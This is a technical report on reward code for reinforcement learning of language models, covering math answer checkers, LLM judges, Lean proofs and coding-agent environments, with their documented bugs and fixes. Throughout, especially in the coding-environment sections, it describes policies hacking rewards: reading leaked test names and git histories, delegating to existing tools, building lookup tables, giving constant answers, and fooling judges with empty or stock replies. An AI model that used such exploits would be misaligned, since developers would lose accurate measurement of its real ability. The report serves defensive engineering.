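# Software engineering practices for reward code in reinforcement learning

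## What reward code is and why training learns its bugs

Reward code is the software that scores a language model's attempts at a task during reinforcement learning. It includes the parser that finds the answer in the model's output, the tests that run against a program, the prompt for any second model that acts as judge, and the arithmetic that combines their results into one number. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use it to improve models at mathematics, programming and long tasks with tools. The score is the algorithm's only information about the quality of an attempt, so a mistake in the scoring can become a mistake in what the model learns.

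### The training loop

The model being trained is the *policy*. In each round, the policy makes several independent attempts at a task, such as a competition problem or a bug report with its code repository. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, including its actions, outputs and score. The *grader*, which many papers call a *verifier*, determines whether, or how far, each rollout succeeded. The rest of the reward code converts that result into a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights slightly to make high-scoring rollouts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The updated policy then attempts the next task. An *environment* is a set of tasks together with its tools, files, sandbox and grader.

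A training run can score far more outputs than anyone could read. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report that popularised this kind of training, the Chinese company DeepSeek describes training one model for 10,400 steps and sampling 16 outputs for each of 32 questions at every step. That comes to about 5.3 million scored outputs.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is training in which a program checks each attempt against a trusted answer or a set of tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, sorts RLVR graders by how they check a response. Answer checkers extract a final answer and compare it with a *reference*, the answer that the task's author trusts. Execution-based checkers run the response, as when a test suite runs a program or a proof assistant checks a proof. Model-based graders are language models, and an *LLM judge* is one that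 developers have prompted or trained to grade. Some newer rewards use no trusted reference and instead rely on, for example, a majority vote among the policy's own answers. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for its reasoning tasks because it had seen them lead to *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task.

### From an answer to a score

A rule-based checker for mathematics can be very short. This sketch uses the three-level comparison that Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, audited alongside other checkers:

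```
def score(rollout, reference):
    answer = clean(last_boxed(rollout))         # extract, then normalise
    target = clean(reference)
    correct = (answer == target                 # compare: exact string,
               or close(answer, target, 1e-4)   #   number within a tolerance,
               or same_expr(answer, target))    #   symbolic equality
    return int(correct) + int(format_ok(rollout))   # aggregate
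```

Suppose the reference answer is 1/3 and the policy's response ends with 12/36 in a LaTeX box. Extraction finds the last box and discards everything else. Normalisation strips spaces and stray punctuation and rewrites the LaTeX fraction as plain text. The string comparison fails because "12/36" and "1/3" differ, but the numeric comparison succeeds, so the answer counts as correct. A checker with only the string comparison would have rejected it, and Xin cites this pair as a known failure.

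The last line of the sketch needs checking as carefully as the others. DeepSeek summed an accuracy reward and a format reward with equal weight. If each is 0 or 1, a wrong answer in the right format earns as much as a right answer in the wrong format. The designer may want this early in training, but choosing how to add the rewards is still a decision about which behaviour to encourage, even though it takes only one line of arithmetic.

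Scoring a code patch takes more steps. The policy works in a sandbox, a sealed-off machine that holds the repository as it stood before the fix. It reads files, edits them, runs commands and submits its work. The reward code then has to restore a known state. *Maco-RL* (2026) isolates and restores the protected test files so that the policy's edits to them cannot change the score. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 120-billion-parameter model across 147 environments, copies hidden tests into the sandbox only at the moment of grading. Next, the harness builds the project, runs the tests under a time limit and reads the results from their output.

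The last step is again aggregation. A harness can give reward only if every test passes, or in proportion to the number that pass, as Zarov and colleagues do in long software tasks. They also subtract penalties, such as 0.1 per token (a word or piece of a word) from a turn that contains a malformed tool call. Each of these steps can fail for reasons unrelated to the patch. For example, if a package server is down during the build, a good patch looks like a bad one.

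Gupta and Joshi identify four places where errors enter: the reference; the extraction and configuration; the checker, test suite, or judge; and any access that lets the policy alter the grader or its surroundings. The short mathematics checker is exposed mainly to the first three, while the code harness is exposed to all four.

### False positives and false negatives

A *false positive* is a wrong attempt that the grader rewards. A *false negative* is a correct attempt that the grader rejects. If r* is the reward that the designer intends and r̃ the reward that the code emits, both 0 or 1, Gupta and Joshi write the two error rates as

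$$\rho^+ = P(\tilde r = 1 \mid r^* = 0), \qquad \rho^- = P(\tilde r = 0 \mid r^* = 1).$$

The first is a share of the wrong attempts only, and the second a share of the correct ones only.

A third possible outcome is that the grader returns no verdict. In the sketch above, a rollout without a box gives `last_boxed` nothing to return, and `clean` may crash. Xin therefore reports *coverage*, the share of inputs on which a grader returns a verdict. Without that figure, a grader that crashes on every input of some kind looks perfectly strict on those inputs, because its false-positive rate there is zero. Somebody also has to decide whether a crash counts as a reward of 0 or removes the rollout from training.

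### How one false positive becomes the lesson

The step from scores to weights is where reward bugs get their force. Many recent systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The algorithm samples a group of G rollouts for the same task, scores them, and gives each an *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

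Here r_i is the score of rollout i. In the basic version, every token of the rollout receives the same advantage. Training raises the probability of those tokens if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative.

Take eight rollouts on a problem that the policy cannot yet solve. All eight answers are wrong. The grader has a bug, though: it accepts a response if the first number anywhere in the text equals the reference, and one rollout happens to open with that number. The scores are one 1 and seven 0s. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), about 0.331. The false positive gets (1 − 0.125)/0.331, or about +2.65, and each of the others gets (0 − 0.125)/0.331, or about −0.38. (These figures use the population standard deviation, with division by G, as in *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026). Code that divides by G − 1 gives +2.47 and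 −0.35.)

With a correct grader, all eight rollouts would have scored 0. Every numerator would then be 0, and the model would learn nothing from the group. Zarov and colleagues drop such groups. With the bug, training reinforces the one behaviour that triggered it and also makes the wrong reasoning in that rollout more likely.

| Scores in a group of eight | Advantage of each 1 | Advantage of each 0 |
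|---|---|---|
| eight 0s | none | 0 |
| one 1, seven 0s | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| five 1s, three 0s | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| seven 1s, one 0 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

The five-to-three row could be four correct rollouts and one false positive. The bug still gets its reward there, but it shares the push with four honest solutions. So the same bug distorts learning most on hard tasks, where honest reward is scarce. The bottom row is the mirror image. If all eight rollouts are correct and the grader rejects one for its formatting, that one gets −2.65, the most negative value a group of eight can produce. (For a group of K the limit is −√(K−1), which Zarov and colleagues give for their groups of 16.)

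A single update changes the policy little, but the policy can learn a bug if it produces the bug's trigger repeatedly. A false positive with such a trigger is an *exploitable false positive*. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) points out that a policy can learn to trigger or avoid an error that depends on its output, which it cannot do with random noise in the scores.

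Training does not always make a policy exploit a reward bug more often. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained three small models with GRPO, using a group size of eight, on Python exercises whose short test suites accept some wrong programs. Such a suite rewards the same wrong program every time it appears. Yet the share of false positives was already at its long-run level in the first steps and did not grow over 400 steps, which fits a policy being rewarded for mistakes it was already making. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and the tasks were short, so the result is only weak evidence that the same holds for larger runs.

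### How reward code differs from production code

People who hit a bug in ordinary software mostly work around it or complain, but training a policy raises the frequency of any output that turns a bug in the reward code into reward. Training therefore searches for defects in effect, without requiring intent or access to the source code. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, notes that repeated reward feedback is enough. In Ray's simulation, a search over a fixed pool of response templates found an exploit in a deliberately buggy mathematics checker within two queries in 94 of 100 trials. The pool contained exploits by design, so the figure measures how little feedback the search needs, not how common such bugs are. In ordinary engineering, the closest comparison is code that faces attackers. Zarov and colleagues accordingly assume that the policy will use any capability the environment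 exposes, and they treat the environments as part of the system under test.

The failures are also silent. A crash in a web shop produces an error page, but a false positive in reward code produces a rising reward curve, just as successful training does. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) considers a grader that accepts every correct response, and compares the case where everything it accepts is correct with the case where some of what it accepts is wrong. Because correctness enters training only through the grader's verdicts, the prompts, outputs, scores and gradients have the same distribution in both cases, and no monitor that reads only the training record can tell them apart. The proof assumes that no outside information about correctness comes in, but a person can provide that information by independently judging a sample of the accepted rollouts.

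Once a programmer fixes a billing system, the next bill is right, but fixing a grader only stops further wrong rewards. The model's weights keep whatever the earlier rewards put there. Gupta and Joshi report that when Egashira and colleagues alternated a faulty grader with a correct one, this limited the damage to accuracy, but the policy kept producing the trigger. That test was harsher than a real repair because the faulty grader kept coming back. Still, a correct grader lowers the score only for wrong answers, so training may do nothing to remove a habit that doesn't harm the answer, such as a stock opening word.

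Finally, correct behaviour often has no full specification. A payroll program can be checked against tax law, but for each Python exercise in Zhang's experiment, success was defined in practice by about three tests. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes such hand-written checks as tests of necessary conditions. Failing one is evidence that a solution is wrong, but passing means only that the checks found no fault. Even in mathematics, the designer has to choose what counts as correct, since a right answer that rests on flawed steps is a false positive only if the designer wants valid reasoning.

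### Implementation bugs and badly chosen objectives

The term reward hacking tends to blur the distinction between implementation bugs and badly chosen objectives. An implementation bug is a gap between the code and what its author meant it to check. The checker that takes the first number in the text has such a bug, and its author would recognise it immediately. A badly chosen objective is a poor stand-in for the real goal, even when the code does what its author meant. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, gives the hypothetical case of a cleaning robot with the objective of minimising visible clutter, which might hide things in the wrong cabinets. The robot could do this even with a flawless clutter detector.

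Gupta and Joshi distinguish an LLM judge's errors from errors in the rubric, the list of criteria the judge applies, because a better judge fixes only its own errors. In one medical study they review, a strong judge avoided the growing errors of a weak one, but judges without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

The border between an implementation bug and a poor objective is not sharp. Dharna and colleagues separate gaming a training signal from breaking an environment's intended limits, but call their categories "somewhat overlapping". Moya and colleagues cite a case that could be either a bug or a poor objective. Models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples, but the grader checked only whether a response labelled the given examples correctly, so the models learned to list the labels one by one. The grader has an implementation bug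 if someone had written down that the rule must also hold for new examples; otherwise, it correctly implemented a poor objective. The rest of this report deals mainly with implementation bugs, because these are the problems that code review, testing and isolation can catch. A written statement of intent matters for both kinds of problem, because without one a programmer often can't tell which kind it is.

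## Bugs found in open-source answer checkers and judges

Open-source projects rarely write an answer checker from scratch. inclusionAI, which develops the training system AReaL, notes at the top of its mathematics grader that it copied most of the logic from the release code of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and borrowed from four other repositories. Oumi, a training library, derived its grader for grade-school word problems from verl, another training library. A bug in one project can therefore also be present in several others, and a fix to the original reaches them only if someone copies the code again.

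Even so, commonly used checkers disagree widely. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or swapping one LaTeX fraction command for another. Rejecting such a rewrite is a false negative, which can be identified without anyone having to judge the case. The audit also included some rewrites that do change the meaning, and it collected 307,420 verdicts in total from four checkers. Two were configurations of Math-Verify, Hugging Face's library for parsing and comparing mathematical answers. The others were a string normaliser derived from DeepSeekMath's code and the cascade of string, numeric and symbolic comparison described earlier.

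| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Inputs with a verdict | Largest source of failures, with its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 79.9% | 100% | whitespace and punctuation, 93.0% |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% | whitespace and punctuation, 74.1% |
| String normaliser | 95.2% | 100% | whitespace and punctuation, 50.3% |
| Three-level cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | crashes on unreduced fractions, 52.0% |

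Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of rewrite it is meant to handle. Across all the equivalent pairs, the two Math-Verify configurations gave opposite verdicts on 49.9%, so naming only the library does not identify the grader. The string normaliser and the cascade disagreed on only 0.4% of the pairs that both judged. The cascade accepted every rewrite it was scored on except those that made it crash. These included all 2,062 unreduced fractions, like 12/36.

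These percentages don't measure how many correct answers a training run loses, because models produce some of the rewrites more often than others. Xin also invented 2,000 of the reference answers, since real datasets contain few sets and intervals. On the real references alone, acceptance ranges from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the cascade moves slightly ahead of the string normaliser.

### Extraction and normalisation

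The grader that Oumi took from verl has two modes for extracting an answer. Strict mode looks for a number after four hash signs, so it rejects a correct answer in any other format. Flexible mode takes the last number in the response, so it extracts 15 from a response that ends "the answer is 12, not 15".

Apart from simple fractions and boxed answers, Math-Verify finds LaTeX only between delimiters such as dollar signs. On 28 January, xiaobanni (2025) ran 18 pairs of answers without delimiters through the library and judged nine of the verdicts wrong (*Some wrong cases*). Adding dollar signs corrected seven of them. Most of the nine errors were false negatives, but the library had also accepted 1 when the reference answer was 1√19, presumably because it found only the 1. The maintainer, hynky1999, kept the rule, saying that rule-based code has great trouble finding an answer in free text,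 and suggested using a language model for that step.

Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration accepts one half written as a LaTeX fraction but rejects the same fraction followed by a full stop or a line break, a meaningless difference that normalisation should remove. In Xin's audit, it rejected 37.2% of 15,704 such whitespace and punctuation rewrites. Hugging Face had earlier reported that a standard harness accepts only about 94% of its own reference answers, and attributed this to LaTeX parsing. If Xin's breakdown holds for that harness too, a few lines of string cleaning would fix much of the problem without a better grammar.

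Replacing one answer checker with another can introduce a bug even when neither checker is faulty. Xin found that Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration accepts 75.1% of boxed answers while the string normaliser accepts none, because the normaliser is designed to run after another function has extracted the answer from the box. Gupta and Joshi report that the choice of extraction method alone can change a MATH score by up to 10 points. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* reports that many models rose by 200 places or more when the company added Math-Verify to its public ranking of open models.

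Such bugs are hard to detect during a training run. *In open RLVR improvement depends on the instrument*, an exploratory study of one small model, points out that most open GRPO pipelines use a single function as the reward, the extractor and the accuracy metric. If that function misses answers without dollar signs, measured accuracy rises even if the policy has only learned to add the dollar signs.

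### The equality test

Xin's cascade contains a false positive that follows from one constant. Its numeric step accepts an answer a for a reference g when

$$|a - g| \le 10^{-4}\,|g|.$$

For a reference answer of 500, the allowance is 0.05, so no wrong integer passes. For 10,000 it is 1, so 10,001 passes, and for 1,000,000 it is 100, so 200 wrong integers pass. Xin tested answers that were off by one. The cascade rejected all 1,081 with references below 10,000 and accepted all 206 with references of 10,000 or more. Its overall false-positive rate of 16.0% therefore combines a rate of 0% below 10,000 with a rate of 100% from 10,000 up. The other three checkers rejected every off-by-one answer.

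A relative tolerance suits measurements and rounded decimals, but not counting problems. The simplest fix is to compare integers exactly and apply the tolerance only when the reference is a rounded decimal. The policy cannot choose the reference, but on problems with large answers, the bug gives full reward to an answer whose last digit is wrong.

The January 2025 list includes a Math-Verify bug in how it read mixed numbers. When the reference was 2½ between dollar signs, Math-Verify multiplied 2 by ½ and accepted 1 as the answer. Hynky1999 confirmed the cause the same day and later reported a fix. In the same thread, xiaobanni asked for 100/3 to match a reference of 33.3, and hynky1999 considered inferring the precision from the number of decimals. If the checker rounded both numbers to the coarser precision, it would treat 0.33 and 0.334 as equal. The maintainer judged the idea too likely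 to produce false positives and dropped it, which is a defensible choice for training.

### Exceptions and timeouts

Symbolic comparison can run almost indefinitely on difficult expressions, so a checker needs a time limit. Math-Verify sets its limit with an operating-system alarm that works only in a program's main thread, but verl scores rollouts in other threads. In a code change that moves scoring into separate processes, yyDing1 (2025) cites a report that Math-Verify returned 0 when verl ran asynchronously, which means that correct answers received no reward.

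A second verl developer, MaxwellJryao, in *[reward] fix*, says an earlier repair made things worse. It stopped the crashes by switching off every time limit, so a single pathological output could hang the reward worker indefinitely. MaxwellJryao's replacement runs each comparison in a subprocess, with an outer limit of 30 seconds. An automated reviewer flagged that the new code caught and discarded every exception, so that a failure to pass the answer to the subprocess, for instance, would have produced a score of 0 with no error reported. MaxwellJryao then added logging. verl's *Reward Loop* documentation page now lists a reward manager that runs in its own process and recommends it for Math-Verify.

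AReaL had a bug with a more obvious symptom. On 7 July, xssstory (2025) released *fix math reward verifier*, a bundle of changes that included one titled "reward is always -5". The patch, inclusionAI's *PullRequest*, includes no explanation of the cause. It replaces the pool of processes that ran the comparisons, limits each comparison to 15 seconds, and, when one times out, logs a warning and scores the answer as wrong.

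The same patch may have introduced a new defect. The comparison function returns a tuple whose first element is the score. The parallel version of the grader takes that first element, but after the patch the serial version keeps the whole tuple as the label. Python treats any non-empty tuple as true, even one that starts with 0, so later code that only checks whether the label is true would count a wrong answer as correct. The mistake affects only users of the serial version, and a one-line test with a wrong answer would expose it.

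Answer checkers commonly score a timeout as wrong. The verifiers library, a toolkit for building environments, allows five seconds for a comparison by default. After that it returns 0.0 and logs the timeout only at debug level, according to Verifiers' *MathRubric*; it logs a warning only if the comparison exceeds a hard limit of 120 seconds. Many training runs don't display debug messages, so their operators would see only a wrong answer. The same correct but unsimplified expression might also pass on an idle processor and time out on a busy one.

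### Default scores

Open-R1, Hugging Face's open reproduction of DeepSeek-R1, once gave every attempt a reward of 1 when it could not parse the reference answer. The reward was intended as a way to skip the example, according to a code comment that Lynnzake (2025) posted on 12 March in *Fail to parse gold solution*.

If a checker returns a reward of 1 whenever the reference answer fails to parse, every rollout for that problem gets the same reward, so GRPO gets no learning signal from the group. But the 1s still raise the reported average. If 30% of the references fail to parse and the policy solves 40% of the remaining problems, the reported average is 58%. In an algorithm without a group baseline, the same default could reinforce whatever the policy wrote.

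Lynnzake had seen the parsing message repeatedly during a run. Other users offered different explanations. One had found a dataset whose solution field was an empty string, and another pointed to a trainer setting that removes unexpected columns. Either fault could make the accuracy reward constant. If every reference were missing, the reward curve would stay at 100% from the first step and would not show that the model had stopped learning from correctness.

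The developers had argued over the right default before. In an earlier proposal, *Solution for Potential Inflation of Reward Metrics for Unparseable Go…*, agulati18 suggested a neutral score of 0.5 for examples with unparseable references. Another user preferred to skip them. Agulati18 replied that skipping inflates a model's score if the hardest problems are also the ones with unparseable references, and that two models' scores might end up with different denominators. The first objection is sound for an evaluation, but the second is weak because whether a reference parses doesn't depend on the model's answer, so two models graded on the same problems would skip the same ones. In GRPO, changing the constant from 1 to 0.5 changes the reward shown on the dashboard but leaves the advantages at 0.

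*Fix accuracy reward for math* (lewtun, 2025), merged on 1 April, changed the reward for examples whose reference answer fails to parse from 1 to None, which excludes them from the loss. The maintainer, lewtun, could not say why the team had chosen 1 and warned that it produced spuriously high reward curves. The change also fixed two other bugs. The old code parsed only LaTeX in the reference, so a plain "6" could fail to parse and give every rollout full reward. It also passed the answer and the reference to Math-Verify in the wrong order. A new test with a wrong answer and a plain-number reference failed on the old code and passed on the new code.

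TRL, Hugging Face's general training library, reached the same default in a different way. In version 0.25.0, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the accuracy reward compared normalised text when it could not parse an answer. By version 1.3.0, Hugging Face's *Reward Functions* describes a function of the same name that returns None if the reference is unreadable. A team that upgrades the library mid-project therefore changes its reward without editing its own code.

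Some code marks "no score" with NaN, the floating-point value for "not a number". Because zero times NaN is still NaN, a metric with a weight of zero can turn the whole reward sum for a rollout into NaN.

### Reference data

A checker that compares answers correctly can still give wrong scores if the prompt and the reference disagree. Reasoning Gym, a library that generates reasoning tasks with code, includes tasks in which the model predicts a program's output. In *Codeio misleading prompts*, RawthiL reports one whose prompt asks for a JSON object, although the stored reference is the list [0, 11, 91]. A model that returned a JSON object with those three numbers scored 0.0, but the bare list scores 1.0. RawthiL asked the maintainers whether to fix the task generator, the prompt or the scorer. Until the mismatch is fixed, training on the task teaches a policy to ignore the format instruction.

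Reference answers can also be wrong or incomplete. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that tried to create bad labels by collecting model answers marked wrong. Of these answers, 16.4% were actually correct, because the reference was incomplete or the equivalence check had failed. In a sample of tasks that ask for a database query, 62% had annotation errors, which work on the parser would not have found.

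### Judges that accept empty replies

An LLM judge avoids most string bugs by replacing extraction, normalisation and comparison with a single prompt that asks a model whether the response is correct, given the reference. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), by Yuzhen Huang and colleagues, found that model-based graders raised recall, the share of correct answers accepted, from 84% to 92% on one mathematics dataset. In training, some of these graders beat rule-based ones by more than 3 points on average. Others did worse because the policy learned to produce incorrect responses that they accepted.

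Judges sometimes accept responses that contain no answer. Zhao and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi review, tested judges on responses such as a lone colon or a stock opening like "Thought Process:". On average, OpenAI's o1 accepted 6.0% of these responses, GPT-4o 14.6%, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8% and Llama-3-70B 80.6%. All four models date from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a current judge would fail. But even 6% is a high acceptance rate for responses with no answer, and the larger judges were not reliably safer.

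Attackers fool judges even more often when they search for inputs that cause errors. Another group looked for triggers among the tokens that a judge was itself likely to produce, and raised false-positive rates above 90% on 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. Gupta and Joshi call this an upper bound. Adding more realistic tokens to a response fooled Llama-based judges 27.5% to 58% of the time, and Qwen- or Gemma-based judges at most 23% of the time.

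Huang and colleagues compared generative graders, which write out a verdict, with discriminative graders, which return a score directly. Gupta and Joshi report that simple patterns fooled the generative graders in up to 77.9% of cases, while the discriminative graders resisted them. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, another title for the Huang study, warns against relying on test-set accuracy, because graders that scored higher on fixed examples were easy to hack once a policy trained against them.

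Judges make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps less than one might hope. According to another study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, nine leading models together provide about as much information as two independent votes. A simple rule that rejects any response without an answer before it reaches the judge would stop a response that is only a colon, but not a wrong answer with a persuasive phrase attached.

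### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Formal proof looks like the one domain where the grader cannot err. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. What the kernel certifies is that the proof establishes the formal statement. Somebody still has to translate the intended problem into that statement, and the kernel has no access to the original. A made-up example shows how much can go wrong:

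```
theorem bad_task (n : ℕ) (h₁ : n < 3) (h₂ : 5 < n) : n = 100 := by
  omega
```

If a Lean theorem assumes that n is both below 3 and above 5, the arithmetic tactic `omega` can prove that n is 100, because contradictory assumptions imply any conclusion. The proof is valid but worthless. A translator could produce such a statement by reversing one inequality sign.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks over five Lean benchmarks and reported 4,833 findings. According to Gupta and Joshi, 398 of these came with a mechanical proof of the defect, so the rest are better read as suspected defects. The findings include vacuous statements like the one above and loopholes in the surrounding harness, both of which inflate scores. A harness that overlooked `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, would have such a loophole. The findings also include unprovable statements,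 which deflate scores.

In training, an unprovable statement gives a whole group of rollouts a reward of 0, so they waste computation and the policy learns nothing from them. With a vacuous statement, a proof can earn reward while ignoring the mathematics, and a policy that meets enough of these statements could learn to look for contradictory assumptions before trying anything else. Automatic translation does not remove the risk. One pipeline, in which a model formalises each answer before proving it, reaches a precision of 84.5%, so about one accepted answer in six is wrong.

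### Why matching rules reject and judges accept

A matching rule gives reward only if the response passes every step and ends up equal to the reference. It is more likely to reject a correct answer than to accept a wrong one, because correct answers can be written in more ways than any programmer lists in advance, and wrong answers seldom equal the reference by accident. A judge model produces the verdict that seems likely given the whole text, without requiring a match, so it can accept a wrong answer if the text is fluent and resembles a solution.

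In the figures that Gupta and Joshi collect, rule-based checkers in mathematics have a precision of at least 0.99 and an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93. On general science questions, where answers contain more words and units, recall falls to between 0.35 and 0.58. An audit of 226,000 rejected responses found that 38.5% were correct. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one study measured 10.4% false negatives and no false positives for a rule-based checker, and 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives for an LLM judge.

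On hard problems, a larger share of the attempts the judge rewards are wrong. If its error rates stay the same and a policy is right in 20 of 100 rollouts, the judge accepts about 17 of the 20 correct attempts and 27 of the 80 wrong ones, so roughly six in ten rewarded attempts are wrong. If the policy is right in 80 of 100, the judge accepts about 67 correct attempts and 7 wrong ones. In both cases, the rule-based checker would reward no wrong attempts but would reject about a tenth of the correct ones.

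There are exceptions in both directions. The tolerance bug and the misread 2½ are false positives in matching code. The checker described earlier that tested labels but not the rule behind them is also deterministic, yet one model gamed it on up to 74% of the hard tasks. In one test, the learned math grader AceMath-7B-RM rejected 39.2% of correct responses and accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones, though the wrong ones were synthetic corruptions. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of error depends more on what a grader tests and who built it than on its type.

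The balance between false positives and false negatives also shifts during training. One grader that worked without a reference answer correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. It also wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct responses on difficult problems, compared with 0.6% on the easiest.

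## Bugs found in coding and agent environments

Besides checking an answer, a coding or agent environment starts a sandbox, supplies files, runs the policy's commands, tracks the session and reports results, and a bug in any of these steps can change the score. Over 200 training steps of the Avalon-M1 run, Zarov and colleagues merged 305 fixes into 114 environment repositories. They had audited the environments before launch, but discovered many kinds of bug only in the policy's rollouts.

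The table gives the number of repositories that received at least one fix of each kind. A repository can appear in several rows.

| Kind of bug | What went wrong | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Reference leakage | Feedback, metadata or error messages contained the answer, the rubric or hidden test names | 60 |
| Session-killing failures | Software limits, server stalls or memory exhaustion ended sessions | 49 |
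| Repeat submissions | The environment graded a task again after the final submission | 48 |
| Misgrading and broken tasks | Swapped arguments, wrong units, wrong references, impossible tasks | 34 |
| Early termination | An input that received no grade ended the episode | 24 |
| Concurrency | Agents interfered with each other's files, counters or grading | 24 |
| Hidden results and false alarms | Checks blocked honest work, or an output limit cut off the result | 23 |
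| Constant-answer floors | One fixed answer earned much of the score | 16 |
| Delegation | A program "built from scratch" called an existing tool | 15 |
| Recoverable solutions | The policy could find the solution in files, version history or online, or alter files that the grader trusted | 14 |
| LLM-grader failures | The judge timed out or replied without a verdict | 11 |
| Reward design | Passive or losing play earned as much as active or winning play | 11 |
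| Task pools | Task lists were unstable or contained empty prompts | 3 |
| Lookup tables | A program stored the expected outputs for the public inputs | 2 |

These counts are not defect rates. The figure for repeat submissions is the number of environments that adopted a software release containing the fix, whether or not a policy had ever triggered the bug in them. The table also omits fixes to shared software. The run sampled only 30,509 of its 2.2 million tasks, so a bug that affected only the other tasks could not appear in a rollout.

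### Answers within the policy's reach

Reference leakage was the most widespread problem. It affected SWE-rebench V2 (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich et al., 2026), a set of 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages built from real GitHub issues and the code changes that resolved them. In the Avalon run, every failed submission to this environment returned the name and status of each hidden test. A test name often describes the behaviour it checks, so a policy that can submit again learns which cases to handle and can ignore the rest.

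Such leaks are easy to write because they follow good habits from ordinary software, such as returning a complete result object or showing the full error message so that the user can correct the mistake. In an environment, the user is the policy, and the result object may include the reference. Zarov and colleagues now return only correctness, scores and counts.

Other environments left the solution where the policy could look it up. SWE-Gym, a set of Python repair tasks, copied each repository with its full version history, so `git log --all` listed commits made after the task's starting point, including the one with the real fix. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* that the ranking service Artificial Analysis dropped the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark after finding that some models had copied solutions from commit histories.

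SWE-smith, which makes tasks by inserting bugs into working code, left each bug as an uncommitted change, so `git diff` showed the bug and one more command removed it. In 519 of 2,698 coding tasks from Xiaomi's MiMo release, the finished implementation was still on the main branch. Zarov and colleagues rebuilt the repositories without the later commits, but in some sessions on another task set, the agent then downloaded the fix from GitHub.

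A grader may also trust a file that the policy can change. One test runner read the reward from a file that the policy could have written. A proof checker recorded the types of the definitions it relied on but not their contents, so a policy could change a definition's contents as long as its type stayed the same.

In forecasting tasks, answers can leak through the model's memory. In a cricket-betting environment, the policy won 61.8% of its bets, compared with the 57.5% implied by a calibrated market. This gap is consistent with the model remembering some match results from its earlier training, and changing the sandbox would not remove that knowledge.

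### Reward without the intended work

In a family of Avalon environments, the policy had to build a known system from scratch in a given language. One submission for Redis, a database server, was nominally in Rust, but its main function started a Python server. The sandboxing tool that should have prevented this failed when run as root, and the grader silently fell back to running the submission with access to the whole file system. Such a fallback keeps an ordinary service running, but here it removed the protection the sandbox was meant to provide.

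Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) met a similar problem in *iCoder-27B* when training a model to write GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. Their first reward required correct output and a kernel written in the Triton language. Some responses included a nominal kernel but delegated the computation to the existing framework. The team began giving zero reward for delegation, but this rule rejected good solutions on KernelBench, a task set that allows a response to replace only some of the operations. The final rule applies only to tasks that prohibit delegation.

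The lookup-table bug took more work to exploit. In one environment, the policy had to write a C compiler, and the sandbox contained both the public test programs and `gcc`, an existing C compiler. One agent compiled the test programs with `gcc` and stored their outputs in a table keyed by a fingerprint of each program. To catch such tables, the grader tested altered copies of the programs, but it changed only names and spacing, which the fingerprint ignored. The table gave the right output for all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest submission scored 289. When Zarov and colleagues also changed the code's tokens, such as by adding redundant parentheses, the table failed on 98.6% of programs.

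An agent can score well on some tasks simply by giving the same answer every time. In one task involving an interpreter for WebAssembly, a compact binary format for programs, most of the tests expected an error. Printing "error" every time scored 28.74, or 75% of the best honest result, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score.

The scoring formula can create a floor as well. One cryptography environment asked for a verdict on valid and invalid test cases. Let p be the share of valid cases accepted and q the share of invalid cases rejected. The reward was proportional to

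$$p \times q.$$

Accepting everything gives p = 1 and q = 0, so the product is 0, as the designer presumably wanted. But flipping a coin for each case gives ½ × ½, a quarter of the full reward. In a simulation, this strategy would have scored about 12,200, eight times as much as a partial but genuine implementation. Youden's J, which Zarov and colleagues adopted as one replacement, is p + q − 1, which is 0 for both strategies.

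Reward-design bugs are closer to the badly chosen objectives described earlier. For example, some rewards rose with the number of tool calls, so a policy could increase its reward by making unnecessary calls.

### Faults in grading and session handling

Misgrading includes both familiar programming mistakes, such as passing two arguments in the wrong order, and tasks that no policy could pass. TMax-15K, a public set of terminal tasks, was missing trusted solution programs that 982 of its tasks needed. R2E-Gym, another public set of coding tasks, included problems with empty statements. For these problems, the policy can only guess what the hidden tests check, and training reinforces any guess that happens to pass.

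An LLM judge can time out, receive more text than it can process, or reply without a verdict. The surrounding code still has to produce a score. Zarov and colleagues first grade whatever they can with fixed rules, and they limit how many times they retry the judge.

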